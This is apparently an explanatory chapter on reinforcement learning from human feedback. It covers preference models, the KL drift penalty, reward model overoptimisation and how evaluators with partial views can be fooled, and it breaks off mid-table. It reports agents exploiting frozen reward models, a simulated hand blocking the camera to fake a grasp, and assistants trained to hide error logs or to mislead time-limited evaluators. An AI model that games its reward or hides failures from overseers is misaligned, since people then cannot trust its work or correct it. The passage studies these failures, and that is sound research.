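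The human raters saw very little of what the agents did. In an Atari run, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips come to 275,000 steps, about half a per cent of the 50 million steps the agent played. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) puts the share at around 0.1%. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing.

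The method is most useful where no reward already exists. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, land upright and repeat, using about 900 comparisons that they made themselves in under an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot went through about 70 hours of simulated experience in that time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward by hand, a formula that multiplied backward rotation by a mixture of terms for height and movement. The robot trained on it could do a backflip, but one that they judged less elegant. They had no independent score for backflips, so the evidence is the videos and their own judgement of them.

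They also used 800 comparisons to train a two-legged robot to run on one leg, and about 1,300 to train an Enduro agent to stay level with other cars. The game's own score would have discouraged staying level.

### InstructGPT and the drift penalty

Researchers had already adapted the method to summarising text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to a much wider range of requests. They started with OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next piece of text on web pages, which means it may continue a question instead of answering it. They called the resulting models InstructGPT.

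About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking collects comparisons efficiently, since ranking four answers gives 6 pairs and ranking nine gives 36. A reward model learned from those pairs with the same formula as in 2017, except that R was now a single score for a whole answer. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the language model to write answers that scored well, using another 31,000 prompts without human judgments.

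During this last stage, the model did not simply try to maximise the reward model's score r(x, y) for its answer y to prompt x. It maximised, on average,

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained gives this answer, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model would have given it. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, and β sets its strength. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made an answer ten times as likely as it was. The logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so the answer loses 0.23 points. If it becomes a thousand times as likely, it loses 0.69. Averaged over the model's answers, the log ratio is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, so most papers call this the KL penalty.

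The penalty is there because the reward model was trained mostly on answers from models close to the starting one. Its scores for very different text are less reliable, and without the penalty the policy could find text that the reward model wrongly scores highly. But the penalty measures only distance from the starting model. It lowers the score of an unusual answer whether that answer is good or bad, and it does nothing about mistakes in the reward model that the policy can exploit while staying close to the starting model.

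Evaluators preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 also had a few worked examples in its prompt. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. On tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%. InstructGPT did not improve significantly on two tests of social bias. Its performance on some standard language tests fell, but Ouyang and colleagues reversed most of the drop by mixing some of GPT-3's original training into the last stage of InstructGPT's training.

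Ouyang and colleagues' contractors had to guess what customers wanted from the prompt alone. During training the contractors put helpfulness first, but for the final evaluations the researchers asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The reward model therefore approximated a standard that its designers already knew was not quite their goal.

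### Human preferences in 2025 and 2026

When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, RLHF was the best-known part of turning a raw language model into an assistant. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which he has kept up to date, now describes it as one of three stages. Developers train a model to imitate good answers, then train it on preferences, and then use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Lambert thinks the preference stage is largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. For example, people can judge the warmth of a reply to someone panicking about a presentation, but it can't be checked against an answer key.

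The Bradley–Terry formula is still the usual model of people's choices, according to *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026). What has changed more is the machinery around it. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method from 2023 that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It works because of the drift penalty. The policy that does best on the penalised objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β). Rearranging this gives

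r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + a constant for each prompt

The constant cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so the preference formula can use the language model's probabilities instead of a reward model's scores. DPO skips a stage of training, but it makes the same assumptions about how people choose.

Many of the preferences no longer come directly from people. The Chinese company DeepSeek wanted its reasoning model to reflect human preferences on general requests, but *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that an earlier DeepSeek model supplied the judgements for the 66,000 pairs used to train the helpfulness reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, includes an RLHF stage with no newly collected human judgements. Its developers downloaded an open reward model and took prompts from a public set of comparisons, but did not train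 on the choices recorded in it.

New human comparisons are still useful where general rules fail. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), researchers collected people's choices between long research reports and used them to train a model that writes a separate marking scheme for each question. General marking schemes written by people predicted those choices little better than chance.

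The companies behind the largest commercial models disclose less. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material used in reinforcement learning, and notes that training may include conversations users have marked with a thumbs up or down. It doesn't give the proportion of preferences that came from people. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) mentions data created by experienced professionals and outside vendors, and users' interactions with products such as ChatGPT, but it doesn't mention preference comparisons. Human judgement still goes into such models, but outsiders can't tell how much of it takes the form of comparisons.

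### What other kinds of feedback reveal

A comparison carries little information. If both options looked equally likely to win, the evaluator's choice is worth one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a way to compare it with other kinds of feedback. They treat everything a person does to guide a robot as a choice c from a set of options C, with probability

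P(c) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′))

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C, r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c stands for, and β is now a measure of how reliably the person picks the best option. With two clips and β = 1, this is the formula of Christiano and colleagues. Other kinds of feedback differ in which options the person could have chosen and in what each option implies about the robot's behaviour.

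Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room that has a rug. The robot has to learn whether walking on the rug is good or bad, whether dirtying the rug matters, and whether it should reach a certain square. A person compares two paths that both end at that square and chooses the one that avoids the rug. The robot can then rule out rewards that favor walking on the rug, but it learns nothing about the square because both paths reach it. If the person demonstrates a path instead, the robot can assume that they preferred it to every other path, including those that stop short of the square or barely touch the rug, so it learns about all three questions at once.

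Demonstrations also have drawbacks. The person has to be able to do the task, and nobody can demonstrate a backflip for a one-legged robot. The robot also has to infer which alternatives the person had. If it treats a shorter path as available when a locked door blocked it, it will draw the wrong conclusion from the person's detour. A demonstration also compares only paths with the same starting point, while an evaluator can compare any two clips. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, for this reason, a complete set of comparisons narrows down the reward further than demonstrations or corrections can. In practice, nobody collects the complete set, so one demonstration can still be as informative as many comparisons.

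A correction responds to something the system has already done. When someone pushes a robot's arm away from a vase, the robot can infer that the new path is better than its old one. It learns where the problem was, but little about the parts of the task that the correction left unchanged. In the rug example, every corrected path still ends at the square, so the corrections give the robot no evidence about whether it should go there.

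Ratings are easy to use because they are already numbers, and unlike comparisons, they can show that every answer was bad. But people find it hard to use a scale consistently, and Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly for that reason. They also simulated evaluators who give perfect scores by training reward models on the exact totals of the built-in reward. Comparisons still worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so much in size, but neither method was consistently better in the Atari games. A thumbs up or down is also ambiguous, because Jeon and colleagues interpret it as a comparison with what the person expected. The same answer could get a thumbs up from someone with low expectations and a thumbs down from someone with higher ones.

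Ratings and rankings do not show what is wrong with an output. *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of feedback on generated text by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, gives the example of a Portuguese sentence that praises Portuguese food as the best in the world but is machine-translated as "The worst food in the world are Portuguese". A score of 0.7 would not reveal that one wrong word has reversed the meaning, whereas an editor who changes "worst" to "best" and "are" to "is" shows exactly what to fix. Written comments can also point out omissions, such as an important point missing from a summary. However, the system has to interpret a comment correctly before it can learn from it, and a comment does not provide a number to maximise. One solution that the survey describes is to have the model rewrite its answer to address the comment and then train on the improved version.

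### What the preference formula takes for granted

The formula assumes that one consistent reward lies behind all the choices, but even careful evaluators can break this assumption. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to prefer the clip in which the one-legged robot moved further to the right and, if the two were roughly tied, the one in which it was higher. Suppose the robot moves 100 cm in clip A, 110 cm in clip B and 120 cm in clip C, is highest in A and lowest in C, and an evaluator treats differences of up to 15 cm as rough ties. The evaluator will choose A over B and B over C for height, but C over A for distance. No set of rewards for the three clips can reproduce all three choices. The robot still learned to hop, so a few circular preferences like these need not ruin a reward model.

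Disagreement between people is a bigger problem. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Suppose 60% of evaluators always prefer short answers and 40% always prefer long ones. The formula treats this group the same as one person who chooses short answers 60% of the time. It gives short answers a reward about 0.4 higher, and a policy trained hard on that reward will give short answers to everyone. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their models follow the preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than human values in general.

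The formula also treats mistakes as random, and most likely when two options are close. Random mistakes cancel out over enough comparisons, but they can still do harm when the number is limited. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) showed this by testing two training methods with simulated evaluators. Both methods did fairly well when the evaluator always answered correctly, but often did poorly when it gave the wrong answer 10% of the time or chose according to the formula's probabilities. Letting the evaluator declare ties or skip unhelpful pairs didn't cause similar harm, and on a difficult walking task it worked better than forcing a choice every time.

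Evaluators' systematic mistakes don't cancel out. If 70% of evaluators choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant correct one, the reward model's loss is lowest when it scores the wrong answer about 0.85 higher. Collecting ten times as many comparisons only makes the estimate of that gap more precise. The choices alone don't distinguish a shared error from a real preference.

Finally, evaluators have to be able to see what matters. The contractors in 2017 had instructions to judge only what happened in the clip, and the same research produced a grasping robot that fooled its evaluators. The built-in rewards for the simulated robots originally included a penalty for using too much force in the joints, but Christiano and colleagues removed it because evaluators can't see force. A robot that strained its motors at every step would have looked fine to the contractors, and without the penalty,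 its final score would not have dropped.

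## Why feedback has to continue during training

A reward model becomes less reliable as training moves the policy away from the outputs that people judged and towards outputs that the reward model overrates. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. This error does little harm while few answers contain apologies. But training on those scores rewards the policy for apologising, and the policy can drift towards a kind of apologetic answer that nobody has rated.

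Random errors in a reward model are enough to make its high scores too optimistic. Suppose each score is an answer's true quality plus a random error, and that both follow bell curves of the same width. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then, on average, only 1 point better than average, and the other point is error. Picking answers with even higher scores still improves quality, but at half the apparent rate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that such errors can't explain why quality eventually falls. Quality falls only if the reward model becomes less accurate as outputs become more extreme. For example, if longer answers were always better among those that people rated, the reward model may learn to favor length, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after the extra words have stopped helping. Gao and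 colleagues had seen this in other experiments with the InstructGPT set-up.

### Frozen and updated reward models in Atari games

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) tested what happens when the feedback stops. Agents first learned to imitate an expert's recorded play in nine Atari games. They then played for 50 million steps, using a reward model that learned from up to 6,800 comparisons of short clips. In most runs, a simulated evaluator compared the clips using the game's score. The researchers updated the reward model every 100,000 steps, so it kept learning from the agent's latest behaviour.

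They then froze the reward model from the best run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent had a finished reward model from the beginning, which should have made learning easier. It did not do significantly better in any of the nine games than the agents whose reward model had kept changing, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three games, the agent found loopholes in the frozen model, so its predicted reward climbed while its actual score collapsed.

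Ibarz and colleagues attribute some of the loopholes to timing errors in the learned reward. It matched the game's score fairly well over long stretches of play, but was less accurate about exactly when the agent earned points. For example, if a reward model gives reward when the character gets close to a key rather than when it picks the key up, an agent could keep collecting reward by stepping back and forth beside the key.

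When the reward model kept learning, the evaluator could close such loopholes. If an agent began to exploit one, the evaluator soon saw clips of the exploit and preferred others, so the next update lowered the reward for it. Scores still sometimes fell while predicted reward rose, especially when the comparisons contained mistakes, but the researchers found lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward models.

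A reward model that guided one agent to a good score can still mislead another, probably because the updates corrected only the loopholes that the first agent found, and a new agent explores differently. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) cites a similar result by McKinney and colleagues from 2023, in which rewards learned during one agent's training sometimes failed to train a new one.

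In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), researchers froze reward models after an early stage of training, which was good enough wherever the early data already captured the true reward. In one run of a simulated control task, however, the agent's predicted reward rose far above anything it could have earned, and its true performance collapsed. The other runs were unaffected, so the average hardly changed, and a developer who looked only at averages would have missed the failure.

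### Measuring how far training can go

Researchers have to measure the true reward throughout training to find when it starts to fall, which would take an enormous number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model instead of people, a 6-billion-parameter network from the InstructGPT project, and defined its score as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used 90,000 of these to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

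They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point by

d = √KL

where KL is the same divergence that the drift penalty in InstructGPT uses. One way of optimising is best-of-n selection, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. For this method KL can be worked out exactly as log n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing from 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4. The gold reward followed the curve

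R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α describes how quickly the true reward rises at first and β how strongly overoptimisation pulls it down. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.1. At d = 2 the true reward is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. It peaks at d = 5, where it is 2.5, then falls to 1.6 again at d = 8 and is back to zero at d = 10. Beyond that, the selected answers are worse than those of the untouched model, although the proxy rates them very highly.

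Best-of-n selection would need about 200 billion answers to reach d = 5, so nobody would see the decline with those values. With a worse proxy, where β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which takes only about 150 answers. Gao and colleagues chose this curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

For reinforcement learning, a different curve fitted better:

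R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at exp(α/β), about 2.7 times as far out. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at about 2.7 and returns to zero at about 7.4. The best-of-n curve returns to zero at twice the distance of its peak. Gao and colleagues warn that the reinforcement learning curve is probably wrong very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite. They also warn against using d to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting model to achieve the same improvement.

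Larger language models did not overoptimise sooner. The true reward peaked at almost the same distance for a policy with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, although the larger policy gained less because it started out better. This is more reassuring than the experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which bigger networks often did more damage with a faulty reward. But Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, and they thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They thought the curves might not hold for models that could.

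Later experiments have found the same rise and fall with other kinds of reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model to exploit. Its experiments used GPT-4's preferences as the true reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a model trained on medical questions with written marking schemes as its reward. On a harder set of medical questions, the model's true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%.

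### When an incomplete goal destroys value

The curves come from particular experiments, whereas *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves conditions under which pursuing a goal that leaves something out must eventually do harm. The paper describes the world by L numbers, one for each thing a person values, such as content diversity or advertising revenue. The person's utility U rises with each of them, but limited resources prevent the agent from increasing them all indefinitely. The agent maximises a proxy that counts only some of them.

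The main theorem is that optimising any such proxy eventually makes the person arbitrarily badly off if and only if two conditions hold. First, the set of feasible states with utility above any given level must be closed and bounded, which roughly means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Second, something the proxy omits must be able to fall far enough. The agent's algorithm makes no difference, because the trade-offs cause the loss.

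Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Suppose the numbers start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total utility of 16 (the starting values are invented), and the proxy counts only revenue and engagement. At first utility rises, reaching 20 when all four numbers are 5. But the proxy is still rising, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero, which leaves utility at about 14.1, lower than at the start. The loss is limited here because diversity and well-being stop at zero, but in the theorem they can fall much further.

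The harm depends on diminishing returns. If people valued revenue and diversity equally however much they had of each, and giving up one unit of diversity always added one unit of revenue, a system could trade away all the diversity and leave them no worse off. But people usually care more about losing something as it gets scarcer, so diminishing returns are plausible for many goals.

Repeated human updating can prevent the loss, under further assumptions. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define how much a person currently cares about item i as its sensitivity

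(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

which is the utility gained from a little more of it, divided by the resources this uses up (C is the function that limits resources). If the proxy contains the items with the highest sensitivities, then small increases in the proxy also increase utility. The person has to choose the items again before the agent has moved too far. In the recommendation example, an item at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s), so revenue and engagement are the right proxy at the start, with ½ each against 1/14 for the others. Once all four numbers reach 5 their sensitivities are equal, and the person should switch the system off. If nobody looks until revenue and engagement have reached 6, utility has already slipped to about 19.5, and the person should tell the system to pursue diversity and well-being instead.

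This guarantee holds only if the agent doesn't waste resources. Otherwise, it might destroy a great deal of well-being in an instant for a tiny increase in revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the safest choice is then to switch it off immediately and gain nothing. The agent must also change the world slowly compared with how often the person checks. Wiener feared that fast machines would break this condition. Finally, the agent must not interfere with the person's ability to change its goal.

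The demand on the person's knowledge seems to me the hardest to meet. They have to recognise which things matter most at each moment, even though they don't have to write down everything they value at once. Designers leave community well-being out of a proxy because it is hard to measure, and that also makes it hard to notice when it most needs attention. The theorem also assumes that the proxy is exactly right about the items it includes, whereas a learned reward model can misjudge those too. The theorem gives a good reason to distrust a fixed goal, but it doesn't establish how often a developer should collect comparisons for a language model. Developers do have one advantage over the person in the theorem, since they can discard a policy that has gone wrong and start again from an earlier copy.

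### Better reward models and earlier stopping

A larger reward model delays the decline in true reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the coefficient β, which governs that decline, fell smoothly as the reward model grew, so the true reward peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance, whatever their size.

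The benefit of extra comparisons shrinks quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on the improvement that M comparisons can support when the policy may move a distance K, measured as a KL divergence. Leaving out constants, the improvement grows as

√( min(log M, K) )

so moving further than about log M gains nothing and risks overoptimisation. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises log M from 6.4 to 12.6. By this formula, 500 times as much feedback only doubles the distance worth travelling and improves the best result by about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and three sizes of proxy. The formula explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in peak true reward, even when random noise had reversed a third of the labels. In some settings log M without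 the square root fitted about as well, but either way the growth was very slow. All the comparisons were between answers from the starting model, collected in advance, so the result doesn't apply to feedback on a policy's newer answers.

Developers can also stop training before the decline begins. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the drift penalty acted as a form of early stopping. It made the policy settle closer to its starting point, but the true reward at any given distance was the same with or without it. They note that this result could depend on their training settings. Stopping early requires knowing where the true reward peaks, and developers can't tell this from the proxy score because it keeps rising past that point.

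A reward that works well for one training run may not work well for a longer one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* describes a method that uses feedback to correct a faulty hand-written reward. When the researchers trained new agents on the corrected rewards for much longer than before, the agent controlling a simulated pandemic improved, but the one managing a patient's glucose got worse. They recommend training a new agent for only as many steps as they used while correcting the reward.

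Another remedy is to train several reward models and average their scores, so that an answer can't succeed by fooling just one of them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show how much this depends on the models making different mistakes. If N models have errors of variance σ², and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ, the error of the average has variance

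σ² ( 1/N + ρ(N − 1)/N )

If each reward model's error has variance σ², averaging five models with uncorrelated errors cuts the variance to 0.2σ². If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models cuts it only to 0.6σ², and averaging a hundred cuts it to just over 0.5σ². Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share many errors. Afrin and Shihab cite earlier experiments in which ensembles often reduced overoptimisation but did not correct the mistakes that all their models made.

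Disagreement between reward models doesn't reveal the mistakes they share. If five reward models all overrate apologies by one point, their scores are the same as if apologies really made answers one point better. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can never distinguish these cases, so someone has to supply an outside judgement. This also makes disagreement less useful for deciding what to show people. Ibarz and colleagues dropped Christiano and colleagues' method of choosing clips by disagreement after finding it no better than choosing at random.

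### Repeated rounds of feedback

Collecting new comparisons brings in outside judgements about the outputs that the policy now produces. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate what this might be worth. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. Every round covers d/k and gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total is

d(α − β log d + β log k)

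Using k rounds instead of one adds a gain of βd log k, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. This calculation assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and a gold model with 7 billion again stood in for people. In each round, the gold model compared answers that the current policy gave to 1,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new proxy and then a new policy. After one round, pushing the policy far from its starting point made the true reward negative. By the fourth round, the true reward stayed positive at the same distances, as long as each new policy started from the original model. Most of the improvement came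 in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth with every method the researchers tried.

Pooling the comparisons from all the rounds worked best. The larger amount of data could explain that, but newer comparisons also helped in themselves, since a reward model trained only on the latest ones, with no more data than in the first round, did much better than the first model. When the models were small, averaging the reward models from different rounds was no better than using the latest one. With models about twice the size, averaging worked much better and came close to pooling.

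The choice of starting policy mattered too. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the policy from the previous round, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, even though its reward models were newer. Correcting a reward model with new feedback may therefore not undo what the policy learned from the old one. Restarting from the original model each round avoided this problem but discarded whatever the policy had learned.

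Retraining the reward model doesn't always correct the reward. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers trained language models for clinical counselling and creative writing, found the tricks the models were using, and retrained the reward model on examples of them. The hacking continued, and the reward model's accuracy on its test set barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. A method that looked for new tricks during training and penalised them directly allowed longer training and produced better answers. But it could penalise a trick only after the trick had begun to appear in the model's outputs, and only if its search identified the trick as a fault.

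More rounds of human feedback have the same limit, because a new comparison corrects an error only if the evaluator notices it. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave out this problem, since the gold model's judgement counts as correct by definition. The same is true of Wolf and colleagues' four rounds and of most of the Atari runs.

When Ibarz and colleagues replaced the simulated evaluator with human ones, the results were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Pong and Breakout, the evaluators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent sometimes earned more reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized the character's deaths, which the game does not do, and the agent became passive. The evaluators gave a new batch of feedback about every six hours throughout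 training, and each batch brought the reward model closer to their preferences, which differed from the game's scoring.

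## When evaluators see or check too little

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI used human comparisons of video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to move between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. The evaluators saw the scene only as a flat picture, so they could not see the gap between the hand and the ball. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth.

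The reward model correctly predicted people's choices, since they did choose clips in which the hand covered the ball. New comparisons can reduce overoptimisation, but here they would have confirmed the reward model's scores, because the evaluators would have chosen the same clips again. A larger reward model would not have fixed the problem either, because it would only have predicted the evaluators' error more accurately.

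A hand that moves at random will sometimes cover the ball, and training makes the policy repeat whatever earns reward. The policy didn't need any concept of someone watching to learn to cover the ball.

### What evaluators infer from what they see

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF does in general when evaluators see only part of what happened. They assume that an evaluator sees an observation o, such as a video or a log, and not the full sequence of events s. The evaluator forms a belief B(s | o) about how likely each sequence is, and values what they saw at

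V(o) = Σₛ B(s | o) G(s)

where G(s) is the true value of the sequence. The evaluator then chooses between two observations by the usual preference formula. Standard RLHF ignores this step and treats every choice as a judgement of the events themselves. With enough comparisons, it therefore gives each sequence of events the value that its observation suggests, and trains the policy to produce sequences that look good.

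One of their examples is an assistant that installs software while the evaluator reads only the log. The assistant has already installed a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point. It can stop there or try to install CUDA, a package for running programs on the graphics card. Trying to install CUDA adds 10 points if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The assistant can also run the same command with error messages switched off, so that a failure leaves nothing in the log. People dislike a hidden failure slightly more than an open one, so a hidden failure subtracts 6.

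Suppose the installation works half the time. With error messages on, the total is 11 or −4, an average of 3.5. With error messages off, it is 11 or −5, an average of 3. The assistant should therefore leave them on.

An evaluator who reads a log with no mention of CUDA can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure (a total of −5) or stopped after the driver (a total of 1). If they think the two are equally likely, they value the silent log at −2. Switching off error messages then appears worth (11 − 2)/2 = 4.5 on average, and standard RLHF trains the assistant to do it. The evaluator would rate an open failure above a silent log only if they were more than five-sixths sure that silence meant a hidden failure.

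Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Evaluators overestimate the learned policy by more than they would the truly best policy, and the learned policy also looks better to them. In another of their examples, a successful installation normally leaves nothing in the log. If evaluators are confident that an empty log means success, the assistant learns to skip the installation.

Suspicious evaluators cause a different problem. Suppose CUDA installs correctly only one time in ten, and the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The best choice is to stop after installing the driver, for 1 point. But stopping leaves a silent log, which the evaluator values at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4. Attempting the CUDA installation with errors visible averages 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5, and the evaluator values it correctly. RLHF therefore trains the assistant to attempt an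 installation that will probably fail, because the evaluator can see from the error message that it isn't hiding anything.

In overjustification, a policy gets the evaluator to underestimate it less but does worse by the true standard. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly hour with an adviser explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

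They prove that one or both of these failures must occur when the events fully determine what the evaluator sees and the policy that looks best differs from the one that is best. The theorem applies to both DPO and ordinary RLHF. In simulations of the CUDA example, the learned policy switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where the formula predicted. This confirms the algebra, but it isn't evidence about people, because the simulated evaluator also followed the formula.

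The gap would close if evaluators knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly. They would know, for instance, that this assistant never stops after the driver, so a silent log always means a hidden failure. Real evaluators can't know this about a policy that training is still changing.

### Correcting for what evaluators believed

A developer who knows what evaluators believed could in principle correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tested this in four simulated cases where standard RLHF chose the wrong policy. When they gave the reward-learning program the evaluator's exact beliefs, it found the best policy in three of the four.

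In the fourth case, the assistant still hid errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether error messages are on or off, so the evaluator's choices reveal only the average value of those two outcomes. The choices are equally consistent with a reward that gives far too many points for success with error messages off and too few for success with them on. Lang and colleagues attributed one of the three successes to luck because the same ambiguity was present in that case.

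Nobody forms a probability for every possible sequence of events in a complicated task. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the hand is grasping the ball. The true value of a behaviour ξ and the evaluator's judgement of an observation o are

G(ξ) = Σ λᵢ(ξ) Rᵢ  and  V(o) = Σ εᵢ(o) Rᵢ

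where both sums run over the features. Rᵢ is how much the evaluator values feature i, λᵢ is how strongly the feature is really present, and εᵢ is how strongly the evaluator believes it is.

Suppose grasping is the only feature that matters in a clip of the false grasp. The evaluator believes the hand is holding the ball, so ε = 1, and gives the clip a value of 1. Grasping is therefore worth 1 point (R = 1). The hand is not holding the ball, so λ = 0, and the false grasp is worth 0 × 1 = 0. The evaluator's praise now rewards grasping rather than standing in front of the ball.

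This correction requires the developer to know which features evaluators think in, what they saw, what they concluded from it, and how far each feature was really present. Only the values Rᵢ are left to learn. The evaluators' beliefs also have to vary enough. If they believe that every grasp they see is gentle, their judgements reveal only what a gentle grasp is worth, not how much of that value comes from the gentleness. One clip of a grasp they believe to be rough would separate the value of gentleness from that of the grasp itself. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if evaluators' beliefs span all the combinations of features that can occur.

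They acknowledge that nobody has a list of the features people use. They argue that the developer's model doesn't have to use the same features, as long as it can express every set of values and judgements that the true model could. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large neural network, since researchers can already translate some of these into concepts that people understand. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the idea.

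The proposal would be a roundabout solution for the robot hand, because a developer who could tell real grasps from false ones could show evaluators the difference, as OpenAI did with its white lines. It is more useful when the evaluator has seen everything but can't judge it. Lang and Forré give the example of a mathematical proof that the evaluator isn't competent to check. In such cases, though, it would also be hard to confirm that the network's representation of "correct" is the right one.

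### An experiment with real evaluators

Evaluators can have all the information they need but too little time to check it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of RLHF in that situation on two language models with 7 billion parameters each. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and writing an argument for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

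They trained the reading model separately with two reward models. One was specific to the task and had been trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. The other was a general model trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models.

Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they watched how people checked programs. Their evaluators mostly wrote simple tests, about 2.4 per program. The researchers therefore gave the programming model a reward of 1 if its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem, and 0 otherwise. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

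People then judged the models' outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each reading question and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. The evaluators earned more money for correct judgements.

| Reward used in training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
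|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
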